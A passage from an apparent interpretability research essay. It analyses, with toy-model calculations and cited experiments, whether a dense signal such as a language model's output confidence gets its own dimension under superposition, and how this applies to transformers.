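Squaring the error produces averages of products of four features. Because the features are independent with mean 0, only two kinds of average survive. One is $\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which multiplies $(|W_i|^2-v_i)^2$ for that feature alone and can differ from feature to feature. The other is $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2x_j^2]$, which equals 1 for any two independent features of variance 1, whatever their kurtosis. The loss is therefore

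$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (k_i-1)\big(|W_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2,$$

and the marginal value is the same as before with $k_i$ in place of $k$. At the optimum, every feature with a fractional capacity has $n_i = \lambda C_i$, also as before, so weights that produce the allocation still exist.

Suppose 7,680 features share 768 dimensions. Each has importance 1 and is active on 1% of inputs with Gaussian values ($k=300$). Each gets a capacity of 0.1, and $\lambda$ is about 9.43. We then add one more feature, which is either as sparse as the rest or always active with Gaussian values.

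| Importance of the added feature | Capacity if active on 1% of inputs | Capacity if always active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The always-active signal gets either a whole dimension or none, depending on its importance. To get a whole dimension, it needs an importance of about 9.43, the same as a sparse feature. Density only rules out a fraction of a dimension, so at importance 5 the network drops the always-active signal but gives an equally important sparse feature half a dimension.

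Giving the signal a whole dimension leaves less for the other features and raises $\lambda$ from 9.432 to 9.444. As a small exception, the best allocation gives the signal a fraction of a dimension if its importance lies between those two values. This range is wider in a layer with only a few dimensions, because one dimension is a larger part of the budget.

With a kurtosis below 3, an always-active signal faces a higher threshold. A whole dimension reduces the loss by $(k_i-1)v_i^2$ in total and costs about $2\lambda^2$, so the signal needs

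$$v_i > \lambda\sqrt{\frac{2}{k_i-1}}.$$

For uniform values this is $1.58\lambda$, or an importance of about 15 in the example.

### The effect of fixing the variance

The assumption that every feature has variance 1 hides part of the effect of frequency. A feature active on 1% of inputs needs active values that are typically ten times as large to have the same variance as an always-active one. In the interference term, these larger values exactly make up for the rarity, so interference does not increase with density here, although it did when active values were uniform between 0 and 1 at every density.

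Suppose instead that all features have Gaussian values of the same size when active, and that the target multiplies each square by the same coefficient $a$. Rescaling every feature to variance 1 turns its importance into $v_i = a\,p_i$. An always-active signal is then 100 times as important as a feature active on 1% of inputs. In the example above its importance would be 100, far beyond the 9.43 it needs, and it would still get a whole dimension if its own coefficient were only a tenth of theirs. (Rescaling changes the fractional capacities of features that share, but not capacities of 0 or 1, because orthogonal directions stay orthogonal at any length.)

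In this model, higher frequency raises a signal's importance, which can bring it above the threshold for a whole dimension. Higher frequency also lowers the signal's kurtosis, which prevents it from sharing a dimension if it is below that threshold. To predict that a particular dense signal gets its own dimension, we therefore need to estimate its importance as well as its density.

The kurtosis threshold also depends on the features being independent. If two features tend to be large on the same inputs, $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2x_j^2]$ is above 1, and the loss no longer splits into one term per feature. Shi and colleagues therefore limit the threshold to the quadratic model with independent features. They also point out that the threshold describes the best possible weights, which training may not find.

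### Networks with other activation functions

Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their network with ReLU and GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) instead of squaring, in both the target and the neurons. As with squaring, dense features jumped from no dimension to a whole one, while very sparse features passed through a range of fractions.

The network of Elhage and colleagues behaved differently, even with squaring in place of its ReLU. Over a large range of importance and sparsity, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, presumably because it formed an antipodal pair. The two features in such a pair have to use exactly one dimension between them, which makes it hard to divide capacity freely. With six features in three dimensions, some features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other, though this did not happen in five dimensions.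 So great importance does not guarantee a feature a whole dimension in every toy model, particularly when features far outnumber dimensions.

In some models, dense features can share dimensions too. In the two-feature calculation with a ReLU, for example, an always-active signal can share with a more important partner. Dense features get a whole dimension or none when their returns are flat or increasing, which depends on what the network computes and how it reads its features.

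Sparse features can also get little or no space for reasons that the quadratic model doesn't include. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. The quadratic model would give identical sparse features the same capacity, but narrow networks represented some of the features well and gave the others almost no length. Every feature got a substantial direction only above a critical width. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that dropping a feature adds the same loss at every width, while the interference from representing it shrinks as the network gets wider. A feature's own density and importance therefore don't determine whether it gets any space, because the network may represent other features with the same statistics instead.

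Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use an allocation model in which returns always diminish. They ask how cleanly a single neuron can represent a feature, and measure this with a score $s_r$, the ratio of that feature's signal to the interference in its best neuron. The network maximises

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)$$

while the scores add up to no more than a budget proportional to the number of neurons. Here $w_r$ is the feature's importance, which already includes its frequency. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy Gaussian measurement of the feature. In the solution, features below a cutoff importance get a score of 0, and a feature twice as important as the cutoff gets a score of 1. A dense feature just above the cutoff would be slightly cleaner than one just below it, with no jump to a neuron of its own.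 Dravid and colleagues developed this model to explain why the number of neurons that recur across separately trained networks grows more slowly than network size, and did not test it on dense signals.

### Blocks of features that share

The allocation rule determines how much capacity each feature gets, but not which features overlap. Scherlis and colleagues prove that if the capacities add up to exactly $D$, the features fall into blocks, and a feature with a whole dimension forms a block of its own. Features in different blocks are orthogonal, and within a block each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length.

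*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) keeps this measure of capacity and derives the blocks from the matrix $F = WW^T$. For any unit vector $u$, $u^TFu$ measures how crowded that direction is with features. Along a feature's own direction, it equals the denominator in the definition of capacity.

If the network uses its full capacity, every feature's direction is an eigenvector of $F$, meaning that $F$ stretches it by a factor $\mu$, the eigenvalue, without turning it. The feature's capacity is then $C_i = |W_i|^2/\mu$. Features with different eigenvalues cannot interfere. In one example, three features form a triangle in a plane and two more form an antipodal pair at right angles to that plane. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair, so if every direction has length 1, each triangle feature has capacity 2/3 and each feature in the pair has capacity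 1/2. The five capacities add up to 3, the number of dimensions available.

In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form a single block, whose eigenvalue is the $\lambda$ of the allocation rule. The eigenvalue of a signal with a whole dimension is its squared length, which equals its importance. An eigenvector analysis could therefore pick out a dedicated signal in such a network, since its eigenvalue would be larger than the shared block's.

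Ivanov and colleagues checked the full-capacity condition in 3,200 training runs of the ReLU network, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, falling slightly short when the features were very sparse. But all features in these runs had the same importance and the same sparsity. In an appendix, they report that capacity is still proportional to squared length when sparsity varies between features, but they don't work out how much capacity the denser features get. The spectral theory therefore describes the geometry of sharing more precisely, but it has no equivalent of the threshold that determines whether a dense signal gets a dimension.

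## What trained toy models do with a feature that is active more often

The calculations so far compare a few fixed arrangements or assume that a network finds the best possible weights. A trained network may end up with different weights. Most published experiments change the density of all the features together, but a few come closer to testing one dense signal among sparse features.

### When all features become denser together

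Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Feature $i$ had importance $0.7^i$, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before it. All 20 features had the same density within a run, and that density varied between runs.

With every feature always active, the five most important features each got their own dimension and the network dropped the other 15. When features were active less often, the network represented more of them, at first by putting less important features in antipodal pairs. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest, but they also shared dimensions in the sparsest runs. Networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

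So high importance delays sharing but does not prevent it. All the densities change together in these runs, so we can't tell from them whether an important feature keeps its dimension because it is dense or because the features it could share with are dense.

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram showing how networks represent two features in one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1 and the second between 0.1 and 10. Both had the same density, which ranged from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination of importance and density, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The networks represented only the first feature, only the second, or both, and the boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt. Their calculation with fixed weights gave a similar diagram.

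The loss formulas from the earlier two-feature calculation show roughly where the boundaries are. When both features have density $p$, sharing a dimension gives the lowest loss if the second feature's importance is between $p/(2-2.5p)$ and $(2-2.5p)/p$.

| Shared density | Importance of the second feature for which sharing is cheapest |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 to 198 |
| 10% | 0.06 to 17.5 |
| 30% | 0.24 to 4.2 |
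| 50% | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| above 57% | none |

Elhage and colleagues also made a diagram for three features in two dimensions. This setup adds an option that matters for a dense signal, because the signal can have one dimension to itself while the remaining two features share the second as an antipodal pair.

Suppose the third feature is always active, the other two are each active on 1% of inputs, and all three are equally important. The loss is about 0.00003 if the two rare features share a dimension, and 0.0033, or 100 times as much, if the always-active feature shares with one of them. With only one dimension, sharing it and dedicating it to the always-active feature gave nearly the same loss. With two, dedicating one to the always-active feature is clearly better because the rare features can share the other.

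### Changing the density of one feature

The experiment closest to the case of confidence has five equally important features in two dimensions. Four of them are active on 5% of inputs, and Elhage and colleagues varied how often the fifth is active. When all five are active equally often, they form a regular pentagon.

When the fifth feature is active more often, the other four move away from it, which stretches the pentagon. When it is active less often, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times sparser than the others, active on about 2% of inputs, the arrangement changes abruptly. The network stops representing the fifth feature, and the other four form two antipodal pairs. This happens where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross, beyond which the pairs have lower loss than the pentagon.

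Gradient descent often failed to move from one geometry to the other, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. A large model trained only once could therefore keep an arrangement that is not the best for its data.

A denser feature can get more room without gaining capacity. In a regular pentagon, the dense feature's two neighbours are 72° away, with overlaps of 0.31, and the two features on the far side are 144° away. Suppose, for illustration, that the neighbours move out to 85° and the far features to 150°. The positive overlaps fall to 0.09, but the negative ones grow, and the dense feature's capacity stays at about 0.4. This change helps if the feature is still fairly rare, because the ReLU usually removes negative interference, but the ReLU can't do so for features that share dimensions with an always-active signal.

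An always-active feature would be 20 times as dense as the other four. Elhage and colleagues describe the stretching in general terms and name no density at which the dense feature gets a dimension to itself. A calculation with fixed weights gives some idea of what might happen at a density of 1:

| Arrangement, with the fifth feature always active | Loss |
|---|---|
| The dense feature has one dimension, two sparse features share the other, and the network drops two | 0.0329 |
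| The dense feature shares with one sparse feature, two others share, and the network drops one | 0.0335 |
| The network drops the dense feature, and the sparse ones form two pairs | 0.085 |

The first two arrangements have almost the same loss. Making the direction of the dense feature's partner 1.2 times as long, as in the earlier two-feature calculation, lowers the second arrangement's loss to about 0.0322, which makes sharing slightly better. A stretched pentagon might have an even lower loss. If the dense feature is twice as important as the others, the first arrangement's loss is still 0.0329, but the second's is 0.0419 before any lengths are adjusted.

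With three features in two dimensions, the always-active feature easily got its own dimension. With five, giving it one means dropping one more sparse feature, because the remaining dimension can't hold all four at low loss. So when there are this few dimensions, being always active isn't enough to guarantee a feature its own.

### Thousands of features with unequal frequencies

A two-dimensional space is unusual because each feature has few directions to move in. Guo and colleagues ran a larger test with 10,000 equally important features. The probability that feature $i$ is active is proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, a power law. In their main example, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and ten features are active per input on average. The most frequent feature is then active on about 0.5% of inputs and the least frequent on about 0.08%.

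In narrow networks, frequent features were the most likely to be represented at all. In networks wide enough to represent every feature, the frequent ones got more space. Guo and colleagues measure this with a leverage score $h_i$, which runs from 0 to 1, adds up to the number of dimensions and is never lower than the capacity used by Elhage and colleagues. In a trained network with 1,000 dimensions, the squared cosines between a feature and all the others added up to about

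$$\frac{1}{h_i}-1.$$

The average score in that network is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, which corresponds to a total squared overlap of 9. A feature with twice the average score would have a total of 4.

Among the features that the network represents, more frequent ones also had *shorter* directions. A feature that picks up a lot of interference from other features needs a strongly negative bias, and a longer direction to make up for what that bias subtracts from its reading. A frequent feature overlaps less with the others, so it needs a less negative bias and a shorter direction. Features that the network drops have directions of near-zero length.

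Guo and colleagues derived the same changes by treating unequal frequencies as a small disturbance of a network in which all features are equally frequent. The derivation correctly predicted the direction of the changes in length, bias and leverage at every width they tested, but overestimated their size. They did not expect exact values because the most frequent feature was about five times as frequent as the average, which is too large a difference to be a small disturbance.

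*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds that the most frequent features tend to have small and nearly equal overlaps with one another. The interference a feature gets therefore depends on which features it overlaps with, as well as on its total overlap.

These results support the first half of the prediction, that frequent features overlap less with others. They are weaker evidence about whether a feature ever gets a whole dimension, because even the most frequent feature in the main runs is rare compared with a signal present on every token.

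A separate run, with $\epsilon = 2$ and an average of one active feature per input, comes closer to including an always-active feature. The formula makes the first feature active on about 61% of inputs, the second on 15% and the third on 7%, while the rest are much rarer. Guo and colleagues report only the lengths of the directions for this run, which changed smoothly from feature to feature, without the usual split between represented and dropped features. The lengths alone don't show how much of a dimension the 61% feature had to itself. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Elhage and colleagues describe a run with one always-active feature among sparse ones.

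### Features that occur together

The features in these experiments are independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues modelled this with sets of features that are always on or off together, although their strengths vary independently. They also trained networks on sets in which only one feature can be on at a time.

With two pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. Three co-occurring pairs were too many for this arrangement, and the networks placed the members of each pair side by side. If two features that are usually on together have to interfere, a positive overlap does less harm than a negative one. When the members of a pair never occurred together, the networks placed them in opposite directions.

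The tendency toward right angles also appeared in a larger network, with two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions. The ten directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. They overlapped with directions in the other set, whose features were rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis.

An always-active signal occurs together with both sets, so this result suggests that it should be orthogonal to all of their features. But in the network with ten dimensions, giving the signal its own dimension would leave nine for each set of ten features, so neither set could stay fully orthogonal.

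When space is short, co-occurring features can also merge. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three co-occurring pairs in two dimensions and changed the density of all six features:

| Density of the features | What the network does with the three pairs |
|---|---|
| up to about 5% | keeps all six features, with each pair side by side |
| about 5% to 15% | merges one pair |
| about 15% to 20% | merges two pairs |
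| about 25% to 50% | merges all three pairs |
| above about 50% | behaves most like principal component analysis |

The network represents the sum of a merged pair of features with a single direction and no longer stores the difference between them. Principal component analysis (PCA) likewise keeps the combinations of variables that vary most and discards the rest.

At first sight this is bad news for an always-active signal, which occurs together with everything and is as dense as a feature can be. But merging depends on correlation, and occurring together is not the same as being correlated. The features in each pair are correlated because they are also *off* together. For uniform strengths, the correlation between them is

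$$\frac{3(1-p)}{4-3p},$$

which is 0.74 at a density of 5%, 0.6 at 50% and zero at 100%. If both features are always on, knowing that one is on tells us nothing about the other. An always-active signal whose strength is independent of the other features is therefore uncorrelated with all of them, and merging has no advantage.

Merging the signal with a rare feature changes little even if their strengths are correlated. In an extreme case, the feature is active on 1% of inputs, and only when the signal is in the top 1% of its range. With uniform strengths and equal importance, the direction that PCA would keep is still less than 2° from the signal's own, because the rare feature varies too little overall to shift it further.

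A network is more likely to merge two *dense* signals. If both are always active, have uniformly distributed strengths and have a correlation of 0.8, a network with one dimension for them has a loss of about 0.017 if it stores their sum, and 0.083 if it stores one signal and outputs the mean of the other. A direction could therefore be nearly orthogonal to all the sparse features and still represent a mixture of confidence and another dense signal that tends to rise and fall with it.

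Guo and colleagues consider the extreme case where features can only be active all together. A single vector could then record whether they are on, and if their strengths were also fixed, a network with one hidden dimension could recover every input. They expect this from the structure of the data and did not train such a network. They did test milder correlations, where active features came in bursts and some inputs had many more than others. Networks then needed more dimensions, not fewer, before they represented every feature.

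### Several dense features at once

Even uncorrelated dense signals may not each get their own dimension. In the "confused feature" case, storing the sum of two equally important always-active features gives no higher loss than storing only one of them and outputting the mean of the other. Other mixtures do about equally well, because the ReLU removes little when every feature is on.

The same holds in larger networks. If a network has 20 dimensions for 40 such features, it can store 20 of them exactly, or any 20 independent combinations of all 40. Each choice keeps half of the total variance, so the data doesn't favor the original features over a rotated set of combinations, and a trained network will usually store a mixture.

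Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and plotted the number of dimensions per represented feature. This average tended to stay at 1 for dense features and at 1/2 over a wide range of lower densities, where features formed antipodal pairs. However, their plot of individual capacities shows that features did not cluster at 1 in the dense runs. The average there is 1 because the features' squared lengths add up to 30, the number of dimensions, which can happen without 30 particular features each having their own dimension.

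A different kind of rotation is harmless. Turning the whole hidden space, with all its directions, leaves every overlap and every capacity unchanged.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the number of dimensions and the importance of the features. If there are as many dimensions as dense features, the toy network has to keep those features at right angles to copy them without error. If the features are unequally important, the network represents the most important ones first, as in the runs with 20 features in five dimensions. But when several dense signals are about equally important and outnumber the available dimensions, the network may reserve a subspace for them as a group. Confidence could then be well separated from the sparse features but share that subspace with other dense signals.

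The ambiguity also affects how to read a more recent experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026). Bal trained networks with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. All features in a network had the same density, and Bal tested seven densities, with three runs for each combination of density and number of features. With 40 features that were each active on 70% of inputs, Bal classified 74% of the features as superposed and 26% as having a dedicated dimension. This is more sharing than the two-feature calculation would suggest, since sharing stopped helping at a density of 57% in that calculation.

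Rotation can't explain the 74%. Bal's score for each feature is

$$\frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

which looks like the capacity of Elhage and colleagues but leaves out the step of scaling $W_i$ to length 1 in the denominator. To turn the score into a capacity, it has to be multiplied by $|W_i|^2$. In a network that stores an arbitrary 20-dimensional mixture of 40 features, the average squared length is 1/2 and so is the average capacity, yet Bal's score is exactly 1 for every feature. A purely rotated network would therefore count as fully *dedicated*. The 74% probably reflects real sharing, although the score doesn't tell us how many partners each feature has.

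The same problem makes some of the other results look cleaner than they are. Bal reports that all 160 features had dedicated dimensions when they were always active, which can't be literally true because the model had only 20 dimensions. At a density of 1%, Bal also found what looked like a new regime, in which all 160 features had a score of only 0.08 but an average squared length of 1.40. This looks like ordinary superposition, because multiplying the two gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the 1/8 that each feature would get if the 20 dimensions were split evenly.

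A control in the same study shows that overlap can also come from too little training. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension, but after 1,500 training steps Bal classified 8% of features as superposed at a density of 5%, and 82% at a density of 1%. After 8,000 steps, all the features had dedicated dimensions. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its direction takes longer to settle. In a model that has not finished training, frequent features may overlap less partly because they have appeared in more batches.

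### Other activations and losses

All the networks described so far apply a ReLU only at the output, so their hidden space has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on each hidden unit, which makes individual neurons meaningful. This version had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each density and examined the one with the lowest loss.

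At densities of 50% and above, each represented feature had its own neuron. Between 20% and 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. At 12%, only one neuron still represented a single feature, and at 8% and below, none did. As in the model without the hidden ReLU, the most important features were the last to share. The set-up is somewhat artificial, though, because copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues found that such a network learns to bypass the ReLU where possible, for example through positive biases that keep its neurons in their linear range.

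Changing the loss makes a bigger difference. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *alternative models of superposition*, trained a network with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each input had one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1, and other features could be present at up to a tenth of that strength. The loss counted only the error in the target, so false readings of other features did not increase it.

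In their main example, almost every input contained some interference. The network still gave all 100 features a direction in the plane, and when they tested each feature alone, its own output was the highest for 31 of them. Without interference during training, that number rose above 50. With the usual loss, a linear network with two dimensions would have represented only two features.

Roe and Goldstein spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings. Commenters on the post objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task far too easy, because a real network also has to avoid reading absent features as present. One commenter had tried a similar loss at the research organisation Apollo and reached the same conclusion. Roe and Goldstein replied that real models may have effective ways of handling heavy interference, and that the standard loss for language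 models also depends directly only on the probability of the correct token.

Their experiment shows that the loss discourages features from sharing dimensions, and does so less if later computation only has to find the strongest feature. That task tolerates a lot of noise as long as the right feature remains the strongest. A signal like confidence is different because its exact strength matters on every token, and any feature that overlaps with it changes the measured strength.

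## How well confidence fits the assumptions

The toy models give a dense signal its own dimension only if several assumptions hold. The signal has to vary, errors in it have to add a lot to the loss, it should be independent of the other features, and later computation has to recover each feature from its own direction. "Confidence" also has several meanings, and only one is clearly defined on every token.

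### Three quantities called confidence

A model has an output entropy at every position, but the probability that an answer is correct exists only where the text answers a question. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) separates these two quantities, treating uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no ground truth, and confidence as the belief that a prediction is correct, which can be checked. Confidence in words, such as "80% sure", exists only where the model states it.

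These quantities can differ. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If the three openings are equally likely, the entropy of the first token is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), even though the model is certain of the answer.

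Stated confidence can also be separate from the signals that produce the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that adding a confidence direction at the last token before the answer did not change the confidence the model later stated, although the residual stream at that position produces the answer's first token. Work reviewed in *The Value Axis* (2026) found that models store this kind of confidence at positions next to the answer and retrieve it later. A signal that exists only around answers is sparse by the standards of the toy models, so the argument from density doesn't apply to it. The rest of this section therefore uses "confidence" to mean output entropy.

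### Always active is not the same as always varying

A component with the same value on every token carries no information about the text, and later layers can subtract it. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows algebraically that a bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

Suppose a dense signal has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its direction overlaps with another feature's by $\varepsilon$. A linear readout of that feature then picks up an average error of $\varepsilon\mu$, which a bias can cancel. The fluctuations around that average remain, with a mean square of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. If the signal is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean square is 1/3 and its variance is 1/12, so a bias removes three quarters of the mean squared interference.

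Real models contain components that are close to constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. These work as bias terms and stay largely the same whatever the input, but they occur on only a few tokens, such as the first one. Ordinary biases affect every token. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) notes that the output biases of attention and MLP blocks are constant additions to the residual stream. A search for directions with large values on every token could therefore find directions that carry no information about confidence.

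The "uncertainty vector" in the 768-dimensional model may combine both kinds of component. It encodes token frequencies, which are the same at every position, but how far the stream moves along it depends on the context.

Entropy varies. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured an average of 2.86 nats in GPT-2 Medium, whereas entropy is close to zero when the model is sure of a token. They also replaced the activation of each of three entropy-regulating neurons with its average over the dataset, which keeps the constant part of the neuron's effect but removes the variation. The loss rose for all three neurons.

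The distribution of entropy also matters, because the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues rules out sharing a dimension only when a signal's kurtosis is 3 or below. If entropy followed an exponential distribution, with many confident tokens and a long tail of uncertain ones, its kurtosis would be 9. Sharing would then be the best choice over a fourfold range of importance, even though the signal varies on every token.

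### What an error in confidence costs

The training loss at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model's top choice is right 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 90%. If it divides the remaining probability among the other tokens in the right proportions, the excess loss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

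| Probability of the top choice, when it is right 60% of the time | Excess loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |

Small errors add little loss, because the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The toy model's squared error is therefore a reasonable approximation near calibration. Farther from calibration, overconfidence also makes entropy a poor estimate of the loss. With only two possible tokens, the 90% prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats but an average loss of 0.98. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generated text equals its log loss on real text, averaged over prompts.

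Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is overconfident when it assigns its top answer a 70% probability. It could reduce its loss by lowering that probability whenever this happens. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that a miscalibrated model can lower its loss by multiplying every probability above a threshold by a common factor and renormalising.

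Neither argument proves that training finds these improvements, but Nakkiran and colleagues think it plausible for base models, which have only had next-token training. In their experiments, base models giving short answers were reliably calibrated about the meaning of those answers, but instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned step by step were not. The pressure to get confidence right thus comes mainly from pretraining.

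Calibration alone doesn't require confidence to vary. Suppose a model's top choice is right 90% of the time on half of all tokens and 30% of the time on the other half. If the model always gives its top choice 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but it loses about 0.21 nats per token compared with a model that gives 90% on the first half and 30% on the second.

We can compare this with the value of a rare feature by roughly converting both into the toy model's importance. In the two-feature calculation, replacing the always-active signal with its mean adds $I_1/12$ to the loss per token, so an increase of 0.21 nats corresponds to $I_1 \approx 2.5$. Dropping a rare feature adds about $I_2/3$ each time it appears. If that feature raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 50%, it lowers the loss by ln 50, or 3.9 nats, which gives $I_2 \approx 12$.

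By this estimate the rare feature is almost five times as important per unit of error, so if it and confidence had only one dimension between them, they should share it. With two dimensions and a second, similar rare feature, the rare features can share with each other instead, as in the earlier three-feature example. If each is active on 1% of tokens, this adds about 0.0004 to the loss, compared with 0.024 if one of them shares with confidence. The case for a dedicated dimension therefore depends more on rare features being able to share with each other than on confidence being very important.

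Measurements from real models suggest that moderate overconfidence raises the loss fairly little. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, and the resulting models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval). The loss was 0.03 nats higher than that of a normally fine-tuned model on one dataset, and 0.10 nats higher than the original model's on another. Overconfidence can't have raised the loss by more than that unless removing LayerNorm improved predictions in some other way.

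### Confidence is already in the content

The features in the toy model are independent inputs, so the network cannot work out one from the others. A transformer, however, can work out its confidence from other features, because the final residual stream fully determines the token distribution and therefore its entropy, as Liang and colleagues set out formally.

Suppose a feature for a recognised fact adds $a$ to the logit of "Paris", while 50,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. The probability of "Paris" is then

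$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + 50{,}000},$$

which is 31% for $a = 10$ and 98% for $a = 15$. The strength of the content feature already sets the confidence. A model with no separate representation of confidence would still have an entropy on every token.

A separate signal helps if the content features alone give the wrong confidence. For example, two features may both raise the logit of "Paris" because of the same clue in the text. Their contributions add up, so the model counts the clue twice and becomes overconfident. To fix this, the model only needs to store a correction. If most tokens need no correction, the stored signal isn't dense, even though entropy is dense.

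Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, to be calibrated about whole answers, a base model must have an implicit estimate of how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer before it has chosen the wording. Their theory requires that the model can easily compute this probability at each step, but it doesn't require a direction that holds it.

Liang and colleagues tested how much the hidden state adds to what the outputs already show. They trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, first from token probabilities together with features of 20 sampled answers, and then with the hidden state included. On the question set TriviaQA, the AUC for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.893 to 0.897. The largest gain in any of their nine comparisons was from 0.929 to 0.965. They also split the hidden state into the directions that the unembedding uses most and the remaining tail. The tail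 predicted correctness well on its own, but adding it to the other part barely helped. This information is therefore present in more than one place, and a direction from which one can read it need not be where the model keeps it. (The target here was correctness, which is not the same as entropy.)

Dependence also weakens the argument from interference. A feature for a recognised fact tends to be active when confidence is high. If its direction overlaps slightly with the confidence direction, its activation pushes the confidence reading the right way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found this kind of helpful overlap between correlated features. Training might therefore favour some overlap over strict orthogonality for content features that predict confidence.

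### A readout that rescales everything

In the toy model, a signal at right angles to all the others doesn't interfere with them, however large it is, but in a transformer a large signal weakens every other feature, because normalisation fixes the length of the whole stream. With 2,304 dimensions, that length is $\sqrt{2304} = 48$. If the stream's content has length 48 before normalisation and the model adds an orthogonal signal of length 20, normalisation shrinks the content to 92% of its size. A signal of length 48 shrinks it to 71%, and one of length 96 to 45%.

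Massive activations are an extreme case. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that they make the normalised vectors nearly constant. If a signal is meant only to record confidence, this effect is a reason to keep it small. But a model can also use the shrinking of other components to flatten its output distribution, and some neurons appear to do this.

The toy model also reads each feature with the same direction that it uses to write it. A transformer can learn separate weights for reading. Suppose content feature $j$ has direction $w_j$, confidence has direction $u$, both have length 1, and they overlap by $\varepsilon$. A later layer can read the feature with

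$$v_j = \frac{w_j - \varepsilon u}{1-\varepsilon^2},$$

which gives the feature's full strength and ignores confidence completely. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the vector $v_j$ is only about 0.5% longer than $w_j$, so it typically picks up only slightly more noise from other features.

Confidence can therefore stop disturbing content features even if their directions stay fixed. It is harder to stop content features from disturbing the confidence readout, because a single reading direction can't be orthogonal to thousands of content directions that fill the space. Shi and colleagues give the general limit for linear readouts of independent features with equal variance. If $n$ feature directions are spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions, separate reading weights reduce the total error by a factor of $n/m$ but cannot remove it.

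The loss depends on the predicted probabilities, not on recovering every feature. For example, softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so overlap that only causes such a shift doesn't affect the predicted probabilities.

### Depth

The toy model has one hidden layer, while a transformer's residual stream passes through dozens. A signal that matters only for the output can be added near the end, and then it needs no dimension in the earlier layers.

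Models can also use a direction for only part of their depth. Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and MLP blocks are counted separately. The activations appear at block 4 and persist until block 62, which clears them by adding values of nearly the same size with the opposite sign. They affect only a few tokens, so this is not evidence about confidence.

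The prediction therefore applies to particular layers. The last layers may have a dedicated confidence direction even if the middle layers don't. If the last layers represent fewer features than they have dimensions, confidence could get its own dimension there just because there are enough for every feature.

### What would count as confirmation

A confidence direction that is nearly orthogonal to a few content directions doesn't necessarily have nearly its own dimension, because a random direction would also be nearly orthogonal to them. In 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine between random directions is $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02.

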